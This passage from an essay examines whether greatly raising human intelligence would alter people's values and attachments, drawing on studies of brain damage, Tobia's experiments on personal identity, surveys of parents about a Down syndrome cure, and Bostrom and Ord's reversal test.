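One objection is that reasoning may only make a person's views more consistent. A commenter on the essay argues that many different sets of beliefs are perfectly consistent. Someone who reasons well moves toward a set close to the beliefs they started with, but nothing marks out the true set. The man who ignores Tuesdays is unwise, but his views may be entirely consistent, so more intelligence need not make him wiser.

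Another objection is that some psychopaths are clever. The essay replies that they don't prove much, because intelligent people also disagree about the nature of consciousness, and a far better reasoner might still settle that question. It adds that people often fail to do what they know they should. But this also weakens the case for expecting moral improvement, because a gain in intelligence would not necessarily supply the motivation that people with vmPFC damage seem to lack.

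In *My Childhood Death Spiral* (2008), Yudkowsky recalls concluding as a teenager that a vastly superior intelligence would also be vastly more moral. He had noticed that he used his own intelligence to work out his code of ethics, and that nobody could explain a moral dilemma to a chimpanzee. He later called this conclusion a wrong turn. The chimpanzee example shows that some moral ideas require intelligence, but a person can have all the intelligence needed to understand those ideas and still not care about them.

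In humans, the most plausible link between reasoning and better values is that reasoning helps people imagine other people's lives, and this link doesn't depend on moral facts. As another commenter points out, someone who gets better at imagining life as a slave will be less likely to support slavery. Most people already have some sympathy, and they feel more of it when they picture another person's suffering more clearly. This explanation fits the finding that the Australian applicants with higher intelligence scores tended to be more concerned for everyone's welfare. It wouldn't apply to someone who had no sympathy to begin with.

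If a person's values improved, their family might be worse off. Parfit argued that the line between one's own interests and other people's is less important than it seems. A father who came to agree might decide that he had no right to favour his daughter over a stranger's. He would then spend fewer evenings with her, though philosophers could call the change moral progress.

Neither side of the dispute settles what a large gain in intelligence would do to one person's values. The orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not whether someone keeps their goals as their intelligence changes. A person could accept the thesis completely and still expect a large gain in intelligence to change what people care about, because whatever raises intelligence could also change goals.

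### Guarding one's own values

A more intelligent person might be better at preventing unwanted changes in their values. *Aligning Superintelligent Humans* argues that people's control over their values grows with their ability to observe their own minds, and that greater intelligence would improve this ability. A woman who understood how rewards shape her habits might notice early that praise at work had begun to matter more to her than time with her son, and turn down the next project. People already do this to some extent, as when a man who knows he is cruel when he drinks stays away from the pub.

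But people who notice a change may not be able to reverse it. The essay mentions people with depression, who often want to enjoy the things they used to enjoy but can't. It also describes a woman with an electrode implanted in her brain that gave her sexual pleasure when she pressed a button. She pressed it so often that she neglected her obligations, though she may have understood well what was happening.

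A value is even harder to protect once a person has stopped caring about it. KD, for instance, had a normal IQ but was hardly concerned about his apathy. A more intelligent person would therefore have to act while most of the old feeling remained, which is difficult if the feeling fades slowly.

Intelligent people can also deceive themselves. Yudkowsky says that his parents had ample intelligence but used it to defeat itself when they defended their religion. tsvibt accepts that very intelligent people deceive themselves but thinks this is harder with things that are concrete and close at hand, since people rarely jump off a roof because they sincerely believe they can fly. If that's right, attachments may be easier to protect from self-deception than ideals. For example, a man can more easily persuade himself for years that he still cares about justice than believe that all is well at home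 when his wife is crying in front of him.

The essay suggests choosing people with long records of helping others, good reports from friends and family, and a habit of self-examination, and enhancing several at once so that they can keep each other steady. A commenter would instead look for people who have kept promises that required sacrifice when they expected no reward. General kindness could turn into a theory that favours replacing existing people with happier new ones, whereas a promise to particular people is harder to reinterpret. The essay's author replies that killing people is not kind. That is true, but a theory that never led a father to kill anyone could still lead him to neglect his daughter. He might keep reading to her every night because he had promised to, but the promise couldn't make him enjoy it.

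### Effects of intelligence and effects of the method

Many of these arguments are really about how someone becomes more intelligent. In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, tsvibt distinguishes several reasons why people with amplified intelligence might have unusual interests or values. Intelligence itself might cause the difference. The method might also change other traits, or the people who choose it might already have been unusual. Knowing they have had the treatment might also change how people see themselves.

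Only the first of these is an effect of cognitive capacity, the *a* in the earlier equation. Yudkowsky's argument about mismatched brain parts is mostly about the method of raising intelligence, while the argument about lost belief in God is about intelligence itself.

tsvibt's *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* describes several possible methods, none of which can yet produce such a gain. They threaten values in different ways:

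| Method | Why values might change for reasons other than intelligence |
|---|---|
| Editing genes in an adult's brain cells | The editing tools can damage DNA, and the person already has attachments to lose |
| Choosing or editing the genes of a future child | The same genes may affect personality, but the child has no earlier attachments to lose |
| Using signalling molecules to make an adult brain more childlike | Nobody knows the side effects |
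| Connecting brain areas with electrodes | Present electrodes kill nearby neurons |
| Simulating a brain on a computer and improving the simulation | Small errors in the copy could distort what the person cares about |

tsvibt thinks the risk of altered values is much higher for the simulated brain than for the other methods. Structures deep in the brain are especially important for values, and they are more varied than the cortex, so they would be harder to copy accurately. The engineers might produce a mind that solved problems beautifully before they had worked out how the original person loved anyone.

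Selecting genetic variants for intelligence could unintentionally make people less kind. Researchers choose variants associated with high test scores, but they have no comparably good measure of kindness, so they could miss it if some of those variants also made people slightly less kind. The near-zero correlation between intelligence and agreeableness suggests that this effect is small on average, but a particular set of variants could still have a larger one.

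tsvibt (2022), in *Downside risks of genomic selection*, imagines a dispute between two people about the Flynn effect, the large rise in average IQ scores during the twentieth century. Alice points out that most people welcome this rise, which suggests that they value intelligence. Bob answers that selecting genes is different from whatever caused the Flynn effect. Bob has a point, since better schools and food don't alter anyone's genes. But if he means that genetic selection has a particular side effect, he has stopped objecting to intelligence and started objecting to a method. He should then say what the side effect is so that someone can look for it.

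The other two reasons would matter in any trial. If the first volunteers are reckless people who dislike rules, their families may find them selfish afterwards, but they may have been selfish before. A volunteer who is told he is now a genius may become arrogant even if the treatment didn't work. Researchers could detect this by giving some volunteers a sham treatment and checking whether they become arrogant too.

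A large gain could also change a person's conduct without changing their values. tsvibt compares intelligence without wisdom to a three-year-old who suddenly has an adult's strength but not an adult's self-control. The child still wants the same toys but is much more dangerous. Similarly, a jealous husband who became far more intelligent might be no more jealous than before but much better at finding ways to read his wife's messages.

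### From small gains to large ones

The measured effects of training and schooling come from gains of a few IQ points. Using them to predict the effect of a 50-point gain requires knowing how the effect changes with the size of the gain.

Take the invented attachment scale again, with a loss of 15 IQ points lowering attachment by 1 point. Three different curves fit this result. On the first, attachment rises or falls in a straight line by 1 point for every 15 IQ points, as opposite-direction symmetry would have it. The second is the same up to a gain of 30 IQ points, but then attachment falls by half a point for each further IQ point, perhaps because some other part of the brain can no longer keep up. The third represents any-change symmetry:

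change in attachment = −(change in IQ)² ÷ 225

Squaring the change makes losses and gains of the same size count equally. It also makes small changes almost harmless, which fits the idea that brain parts can tolerate minor mismatches.

| Change in IQ | Straight line | Line that breaks at 30 | Any-change curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| −15 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| +5 | +0.3 | +0.3 | −0.1 |
| +15 | +1.0 | +1.0 | −1.0 |
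| +30 | +2.0 | +2.0 | −4.0 |
| +50 | +3.3 | −8.0 | −11.1 |

At a gain of 5 points, all three curves predict almost no change. At 50 points, one predicts slightly more love and the other two predict a serious loss. The any-change curve has a slope of zero at a gain of zero, so someone who believes in any-change symmetry would expect a study of very small gains to find no effect.

Larger gains would make it much easier to tell the straight line from the any-change curve. If individual changes in attachment have a standard deviation of 10 points, a trial would need about 8,000 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of telling them apart at a gain of 5 IQ points. At a gain of 15 points, it would need about 400 in each group. Researchers could also compare gains with losses of the same size. The effects of gaining and losing 15 points add up to zero on the straight line and to −2 on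 the any-change curve.

About one person in 2,300 has an IQ of 150 or higher, so researchers could compare someone who went from 100 to 150 with people who have always been that intelligent. The target in tsvibt's overview is much higher, at seven standard deviations above the average, or an IQ of about 205. Only about one person in a trillion would reach that level naturally, and only about 100 billion people have ever lived, so there has probably never been such a person. IQ tests also can't measure that high.

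*HIA and X-risk part 2* collects possible objections, not all of which tsvibt endorses. One is that nobody understands such extreme intelligence and most changes are bad, so large unpredictable effects would probably be bad. This is a good reason to fear random changes to the brain. It is a weaker reason to fear the effects of clearer thinking, because they aren't random, but someone who can't predict those effects shouldn't assume they will be good either.

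Raising intelligence in small steps would help only if the damage also came gradually. Suppose the second curve were correct and a woman gained 10 points at a time. Her attachment would rise slightly after each of the first three steps, so her family would have good reason to encourage a fourth. After that step, her attachment would be 3 points lower than when she began. She might be able to stop taking a drug, but she might not be able to reverse edits to the genes in her brain cells.

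## Who judges whether a change is a loss

A woman whose love for her family faded after a gain in intelligence might not think she had lost anything, though her husband would probably disagree. Such disagreements matter for the evidence as well as the ethics, because much of what researchers know about changed values comes from relatives, and people may judge two equally large changes differently when they approve of only one.

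### Phineas Gage in reverse

Tobia (2015), in *Personal identity and the Phineas Gage effect*, tested this with a simplified story about Gage. Each of 140 people read one of two versions. In one, Phineas enjoys helping people until an iron spike flies into his head, and afterwards he enjoys harming them. In the other, a cruel man becomes kind. The real Gage became rude and unreliable, according to his doctor, but not sadistic.

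The participants then read about two people who disagree. Art thinks the man after the accident is still Phineas, while Bart thinks Phineas no longer exists and a different person has taken his place. Participants rated whom they agreed with, from 1 (strongly with Art) to 7 (strongly with Bart).

People who read about the cruel man becoming kind agreed more strongly that he was still Phineas. But both groups' averages were below 4, the middle of the scale, so most readers saw even the kind man who turned cruel as more like the same person than a different one.

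A second experiment used a story by Derek Parfit. A young Russian nobleman with socialist ideals will inherit large estates. He signs a document that will give the land to the peasants and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise never to consent, even if he begs her when he is older, and years later he does beg her. In Tobia's reversed version, the young man wants to keep the land and the old man wants to give it away. Readers were more inclined to see the generous old man as the same person he was when young, and as free to release his wife from her promise.

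In *Personal Identity, Direction of Change, and Neuroethics*, Tobia then asked about a patient's rights. In one version of the case, John, a kind man, gives a laboratory his brain scans, genetic material and personal memories. The laboratory will destroy the data at his request but no one else's. After a car accident, surgeons transplant part of another brain into him, and he wakes up cruel. He dislikes the research about kind John and wants the data destroyed. In the other version, John is cruel before the accident and wakes up kind.

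| Story | Average rating for improvement | Average rating for deterioration | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phineas Gage | 2.61 | 3.26 | 0.36 |
| Russian nobleman | 2.85 | 3.63 | 0.40 |
| John's data | 2.77 | 3.80 | 0.52 |

Lower ratings are closer to "same person". The differences are moderate. If we picked one reader of each version of John's story at random, the one who read about the improvement would give the lower rating roughly 64% of the time.

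John's story has the largest difference but is the hardest to interpret. Participants gave a single rating for two questions, whether the patient was still John and whether he should therefore be allowed to destroy the data. Someone might think he is still John but not want a cruel man to destroy the records of a kind one. The transplant also gives people a reason to doubt that he is John, whatever his character.

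### The good true self

One explanation is that people think everyone has a true self and that it is good. The psychologists George Newman and Paul Bloom, with the philosopher Joshua Knobe, found that people see someone's good traits as more essential to who that person is than the bad ones. On this view, a cruel man who becomes kind is showing his true self, while a kind man who becomes cruel has lost his.

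What counts as good depends on who is judging. Newman and his colleagues found that liberals and conservatives disagreed about which changes revealed a person's true self, with each group tending to pick the changes it approved of. A reader who thinks the nobleman's land should stay in his family might call his late generosity a deterioration.

A rival explanation is that the two changes may not seem equally large to readers. Vilius Dranseika raises this possibility in a comment on The Brains Blog's *Neuroethics Symposium on Tobia's "Personal Identity, Direction of Change, and Neuroethics"*. If people expect others to become better as they grow up, turning cruel would seem like a bigger change because it reverses the expected direction, as when a moving ball has to stop before it can roll back. Dranseika asked people in a small pilot study how big each change was, but nearly everyone rated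 both as extremely big, so he couldn't tell whether one seemed bigger.

Tobia suspects the answer lies partly in how we expect people to develop. Nobody doubts that an eloquent woman of 22 is the same person as the toddler who spoke in two-word sentences. If she gradually lost her language until she spoke like a toddler, people would probably be less sure that she was still the same person.

Tobia also discusses *Flowers for Algernon*, Daniel Keyes's novel about Charlie, a man with an intellectual disability who becomes brilliant after an operation and then loses his intelligence again. One critic sees the brilliant Charlie as the real Charlie, whom his disability had suppressed, and another describes his decline as a kind of death. Yet the two changes are about equally large, because Charlie is very similar at the beginning and end of the book. It is also debatable whether the first change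 is an improvement, because the brilliant Charlie is more selfish.

### Biased reports and biased forecasts

If relatives think in this way, they may under-report changes for the better. A wife may say her husband is finally himself if he becomes gentler after a stroke, but that he is gone if he becomes colder. Suppose 100 patients become warmer and 100 become colder by the same amount, and 40 families in the first group and 60 in the second say their relative is a different person. A researcher who counts only those answers will conclude that 60% of changes are for the worse, when the true figure is 50%.

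This bias could be one reason why improvements like those King and colleagues found have received little attention. It can't explain why patients with frontotemporal dementia seemed more changed to their families than patients with Alzheimer's disease, since both diseases make people worse. The bias is probably also stronger when people are asked "Is he still the same person underneath?", which makes them think about a true self, than when they are asked "How often does he ask about your day?", which a wife can answer without deciding who her husband really is.

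Forecasts about enhancement could be wrong in either direction. Someone who sees higher intelligence as an improvement may assume that a person's values would survive it, without considering what else might change. Tobia cites a study in which neurosurgical patients were not worried before their operations about changes to their identity, and suggests that they may have seen the expected changes as improvements. Someone who imagines a cold genius will instead expect the person they know to disappear. In both cases, the forecast may come from how the forecaster feels about the result rather than from knowledge of the brain.

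Researchers could test this by giving two groups the same description of a woman who gains 40 IQ points, sees her old friends less often and reads more. They would tell one group that she is delighted with her new life and the other that her friends think she has become a snob. If only the second group predicted that she would stop loving her husband, her friends' opinion would be causing that prediction, even though it isn't about her marriage.

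### What parents said about a cure for Down syndrome

Some parents have had to think about this question for their own children. For *A 'cure' for Down syndrome*, Inglis, Lohn and colleagues (2014) sent a questionnaire to members of a Down syndrome society in British Columbia, and 101 parents replied. An extra copy of chromosome 21 causes Down syndrome, which usually involves some intellectual disability.

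| Parents' view | Share |
|---|---|
| Viewed reversing the intellectual disability positively | 61% |
| Would cure their child of Down syndrome | 41% |
| Were unsure whether they would | 32% |
| Would not | 27% |

Parents surveyed about a cure for Down syndrome most often wanted one so that their child would be more independent. Disability Scoop's *If Down Syndrome Cure Discovered, Most Parents Might Decline* reports that those who found caring for their child hardest were the most likely to want a cure. According to Lin, who described the survey for the University of British Columbia, many parents worried that a cure would change their child's personality, and half questioned the motive for developing one. Many found treatment before or soon after birth more acceptable.

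Edwina Jeffrey told Lin that she would not change how her adult daughter Andrea gets happy over the simplest things and brings a lot of joy into the family's life.

At least 20% of the parents welcomed the idea of reversing the disability but did not say they would choose a cure. Their hesitation can't be only about intelligence, because a cure would also remove the extra chromosome's other effects. The effects of higher intelligence are likewise distinct from the effects of the method that produces it.

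Only 41% of the people who received the questionnaire answered it, and parents who join a Down syndrome society may think differently from those who don't. With 101 answers, chance could move each figure by about 10 percentage points. But a later survey of 532 parents and caregivers by Michie, Allyse and Riggan found similar worries. Many were torn between wanting a better quality of life for their child and not wanting to erase the child's personality.

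Parents also differ on whether a genetic condition is part of who their child is. Elliott, Ahlawat and colleagues (2022), in *I wouldn't want anything that would change who he is*, analysed 27 interviews with parents of children who had an extra copy of chromosome 13, 18 or 21 (trisomy 13, trisomy 18 or Down syndrome). One parent compared Down syndrome to diabetes. Another, whose baby had died, said "He is Trisomy 18". Parents who saw the condition as a set of medical problems tended to favour gene editing, and those who saw it as the child's identity tended to oppose it.

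The true-self explanation fits this, since parents who love a trait may come to think of it as essential to their child. Severity could also explain it. An extra copy of chromosome 13 or 18 often causes death in infancy, and parents of children with these conditions were more likely to describe them in medical terms. A parent whose child might die has reason to want treatment, whether or not they see the condition as part of who the child is.

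None of these parents had seen a child change after a cure, so their answers are evidence of what they value and fear, not of what would happen. They also answered for their children, who may want something different. A mother may dread losing her cheerful daughter, while the daughter would like to live in her own flat. The researchers who ran the Canadian survey want to ask people with Down syndrome themselves.

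### Preferring a change and staying the same

In *The Diachronic Self, chapter 4* (2014), the philosopher Max More argues that approving of a change does not make it small. He judges the size of a change by "connectedness", which is how much of an earlier person's psychology survives in the later one. Connectedness depends on how many of the earlier characteristics remain and how important they are, not on whether anyone likes the result.

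More distinguishes deterioration from augmentation. Deterioration weakens or destroys a characteristic without replacing it, while augmentation keeps at least part of the characteristic and adds to or alters it. Augmentation usually reduces connectedness less than deterioration does. A woman who learns Spanish has lost nothing because she still speaks English, whether or not learning Spanish is good for her.

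In an invented example, a woman has ten equally important characteristics. A mild stroke would destroy two of them, leaving eight. An enhancement would give her ten excellent new abilities but replace five of her old characteristics, leaving only five of the original ten. She might much prefer the enhancement, but it would break more of her connection to her earlier self. According to More, a sudden and drastic enough improvement could even end one person's existence and put another in their place, as a massive stroke might.

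The philosopher Raymond Martin imagines an operation that would instantly turn people into whoever they most want to be but erase many of their memories. He believes most people would choose it, which would show that they care more about becoming their ideal self than about remaining who they are. But More argues that most of them would remain who they are, because values are the core of a person's identity and memories matter much less. An ideal self has to fit the ideals of the person who imagines it, so someone who values honesty won't choose to become a liar.

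More's argument is a reasonable answer to Martin, but it applies only to an operation that does what the patient asked for. A man may choose higher intelligence because he wants to be a better father and then find that he has lost interest in his children. The argument shows that the man would not have chosen this result, but it doesn't rule the result out.

Philosophers also disagree about whether someone must keep their values to remain the same person. *Could You Merge With AI?* (Turner and Schneider, 2020) explains that some theories require continuity of memories, beliefs and personality, while another holds that a person is essentially their body and brain. On the second theory, a woman who kept her own brain would be the same person even if she no longer loved anyone. Her husband would still have lost her love, so we can tell that something valuable is gone without deciding which theory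 is right.

### Judges who know both states

If relatives are biased and approval is a poor measure of whether someone has stayed the same, perhaps the person who changed should decide whether the change is a loss. Patients with brain damage are often poor judges of this. KD was hardly concerned about his apathy, and MJ wondered why his temper upset his partner. A person who became much more intelligent might be a far better judge, because she could understand her new life and remember her old one.

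John Stuart Mill used a similar idea in *Utilitarianism*, where he argued that the better of two pleasures is the one that almost everybody who knows both would prefer. Someone who has never understood a poem, for example, can't judge whether poetry is better than a simple children's game. Mill thought that people who know both kinds of pleasure would not give up their higher faculties for any amount of the simpler kind. By this standard, an enhanced woman who was glad to have changed would be a better judge than a damaged man who was content.

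The obvious reply is that people approve of their new values after both brain damage and gains in intelligence, because they judge by those values. If an operation made a man care only about number theory, he would consider the evenings he had spent with his daughter a waste of time. Even if he remembered each one perfectly, he would judge it by what he cares about now. His high intelligence would make him better at defending his judgment, but not necessarily more likely to be right.

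Mill observed that people can lose the capacity for nobler feelings, and he did not count their later preference for lower pleasures as a competent judgment. The same should apply to love. A woman who remembers that she loved her husband, but can no longer feel anything like it, now has direct experience of only one of the two states. She would be a competent judge of her marriage only if she could still feel love and had decided, for reasons she could give, that something else mattered more.

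People do not always approve of their new state, however. The Brains Blog symposium discusses a man in his forties who became sexually interested in children because of a tumour in his orbitofrontal cortex. He knew that his behaviour was wrong and was afraid of what he might do. The urges disappeared when surgeons removed the tumour and came back when it regrew. Jennifer Rowe, one of the commentators, is inclined to see him as the same man throughout because he kept his old moral standards and rejected what he had become.

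We can therefore learn more from a patient's disapproval than from her approval. Suppose 95% of people whose values survive a treatment are glad they had it, 80% of people whose values it replaces are also glad, and everyone else regrets it. If we start by thinking the two outcomes equally likely, hearing that a patient is glad would raise the chance that her values survived only from 50% to 54%. Hearing that she regrets the treatment would lower it to 20%.

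### Approval before, approval after and gradual change

The advantage of seeking approval before the change is that the person still has their old values. The father with frontotemporal dementia would surely have refused to become indifferent to his family. But this standard also rules out changes that turn out well. A young bigot might be appalled to learn that he will welcome an immigrant son-in-law at 60. People can also fail to foresee what they would gain. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, early relatives of humans, debating whether to become as intelligent as we are. Its members couldn't have imagined literature or music, so they could hardly have approved of them.

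Asking whether the person approves after the change avoids that problem, but it accepts any change that removes the wish to object. Accepting only slow change can seem like a compromise. The Uehiro Centre's *Effort, psychological continuity, human enhancement and superintelligence* argues that a sudden change loses something valuable even when it leads to the same views as a slow one. It compares a racist who changes his mind over years of experience and reflection with one who takes a pill and wakes up tolerant. Many more thoughts, intentions and decisions link the first man to his earlier self.

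Speed alone is a poor guide, though. Frontotemporal dementia and value drift are both slow, while removing a tumour takes an afternoon. Applying all three standards at once doesn't solve the problem either:

| Change | Would the person have approved before? | Does the person object afterwards? | Was it gradual? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A father loses his empathy to dementia | No | Often not | Yes |
| A bigot becomes tolerant through experience | Probably not | No | Yes |
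| A bigot chooses a pill that makes him tolerant | Yes | No | No |
| Surgery removes a tumour that causes unwanted urges | Yes | No | No |

The father and the bigot who learned from experience get the same three answers, although the father's change is a disaster and the bigot's is moral growth. They differ in how the change happened. The bigot met people who proved him wrong, and he still understands his old view and can explain why it was wrong. The father learned nothing about his daughter that made her less worth loving, and he couldn't explain why he had stopped asking about her.

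A reversible treatment would allow a better test. Suppose a woman takes a drug that greatly raises her intelligence for three months and then stops for three months. While she is on the drug, she writes down what she thinks of her marriage, and she reads her notes after it has worn off and her old feelings have returned. If she approves of the change in both states, that is much stronger evidence than approval in one. If in each state she approves only of the values she has at the time, her opinion can't settle whether the change is a loss. She might also be unable to follow her own reasoning once the drug wore off, as happens to Charlie in *Flowers for Algernon*. And many proposed ways to raise intelligence would be hard to reverse.

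### What the reversal test can settle

People may also resist a change simply because they are used to things as they are. Bostrom and Ord describe a survey of two groups of Californian electricity customers, one with much more reliable service than the other. Each group chose among six combinations of price and reliability. About 60% of those with reliable service wanted to keep what they had, as did about 58% of those with unreliable service. Fewer than 6% of either group chose what the other group had.

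Bostrom and Ord designed the reversal test to expose status quo bias. Anyone who thinks that raising and lowering intelligence would both be bad should explain why the present level is best. They might argue, for instance, that the transition would be too disruptive or would risk great harm.

Bostrom and Ord add a "double reversal test" for people who offer such reasons. In their example, a chemical in the water supply is about to cause mild brain damage, and a safe gene therapy would raise everyone's intelligence by just enough to cancel it out. Most people would use the therapy. Years later the chemical starts to disappear, and everyone will end up more intelligent than they were originally. They argue that if it seems absurd to poison the water again to prevent this, it would also be good to use the therapy without any poison.

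Tobia suggests a version of this test for judgments about identity. Someone may believe that a woman with advanced dementia is no longer the person who signed instructions about her medical care, so doctors can ignore the instructions. That person should ask whether they would say the same if she had changed just as much for the better. If not, they need to explain why the direction of the change matters.

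The tests can show that someone has no good reason for their view, but not that their prediction is false. They concern whether a change would be good overall. A rise in everyone's intelligence might lead to cures for diseases and also end some marriages, and a person could reasonably want the cures while mourning the marriages.

Bostrom and Ord acknowledge that the simple test is also weaker for very large gains. It would be a strange coincidence if an IQ of 100 were better than both 99 and 101, but much less strange if the best level lay somewhere between 50 and 150. They also accept that a radical enhancement might turn someone into a different person, which could be bad for the person who existed before. But they point out that children's minds change enormously as they grow up, and people don't generally think this is bad for the children.

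The comparison with childhood is encouraging, because most people still love their parents after growing up to understand far more than they did at four. But a child's abilities to reason and to love normally develop together over many years, and a treatment for adults might change only one of them. Someone could refuse to poison the water, welcome the higher intelligence and still find a year later that they had grown apart from their family.
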